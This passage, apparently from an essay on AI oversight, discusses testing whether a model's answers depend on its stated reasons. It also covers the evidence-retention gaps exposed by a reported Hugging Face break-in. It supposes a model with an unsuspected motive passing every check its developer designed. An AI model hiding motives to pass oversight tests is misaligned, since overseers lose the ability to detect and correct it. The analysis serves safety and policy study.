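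A developer can test, before and after a round of training, whether a model's answers still depend on its stated reasons, and go back to an earlier version if they don't. Of the differences from law, this one most clearly makes training pressure safer than the legal evidence suggests. But the test only covers influences that someone thinks to vary, so a model with an unsuspected motive could pass every comparison its developer designed.

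The developer also has to keep the model. Henry notes that METR could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence to keep.
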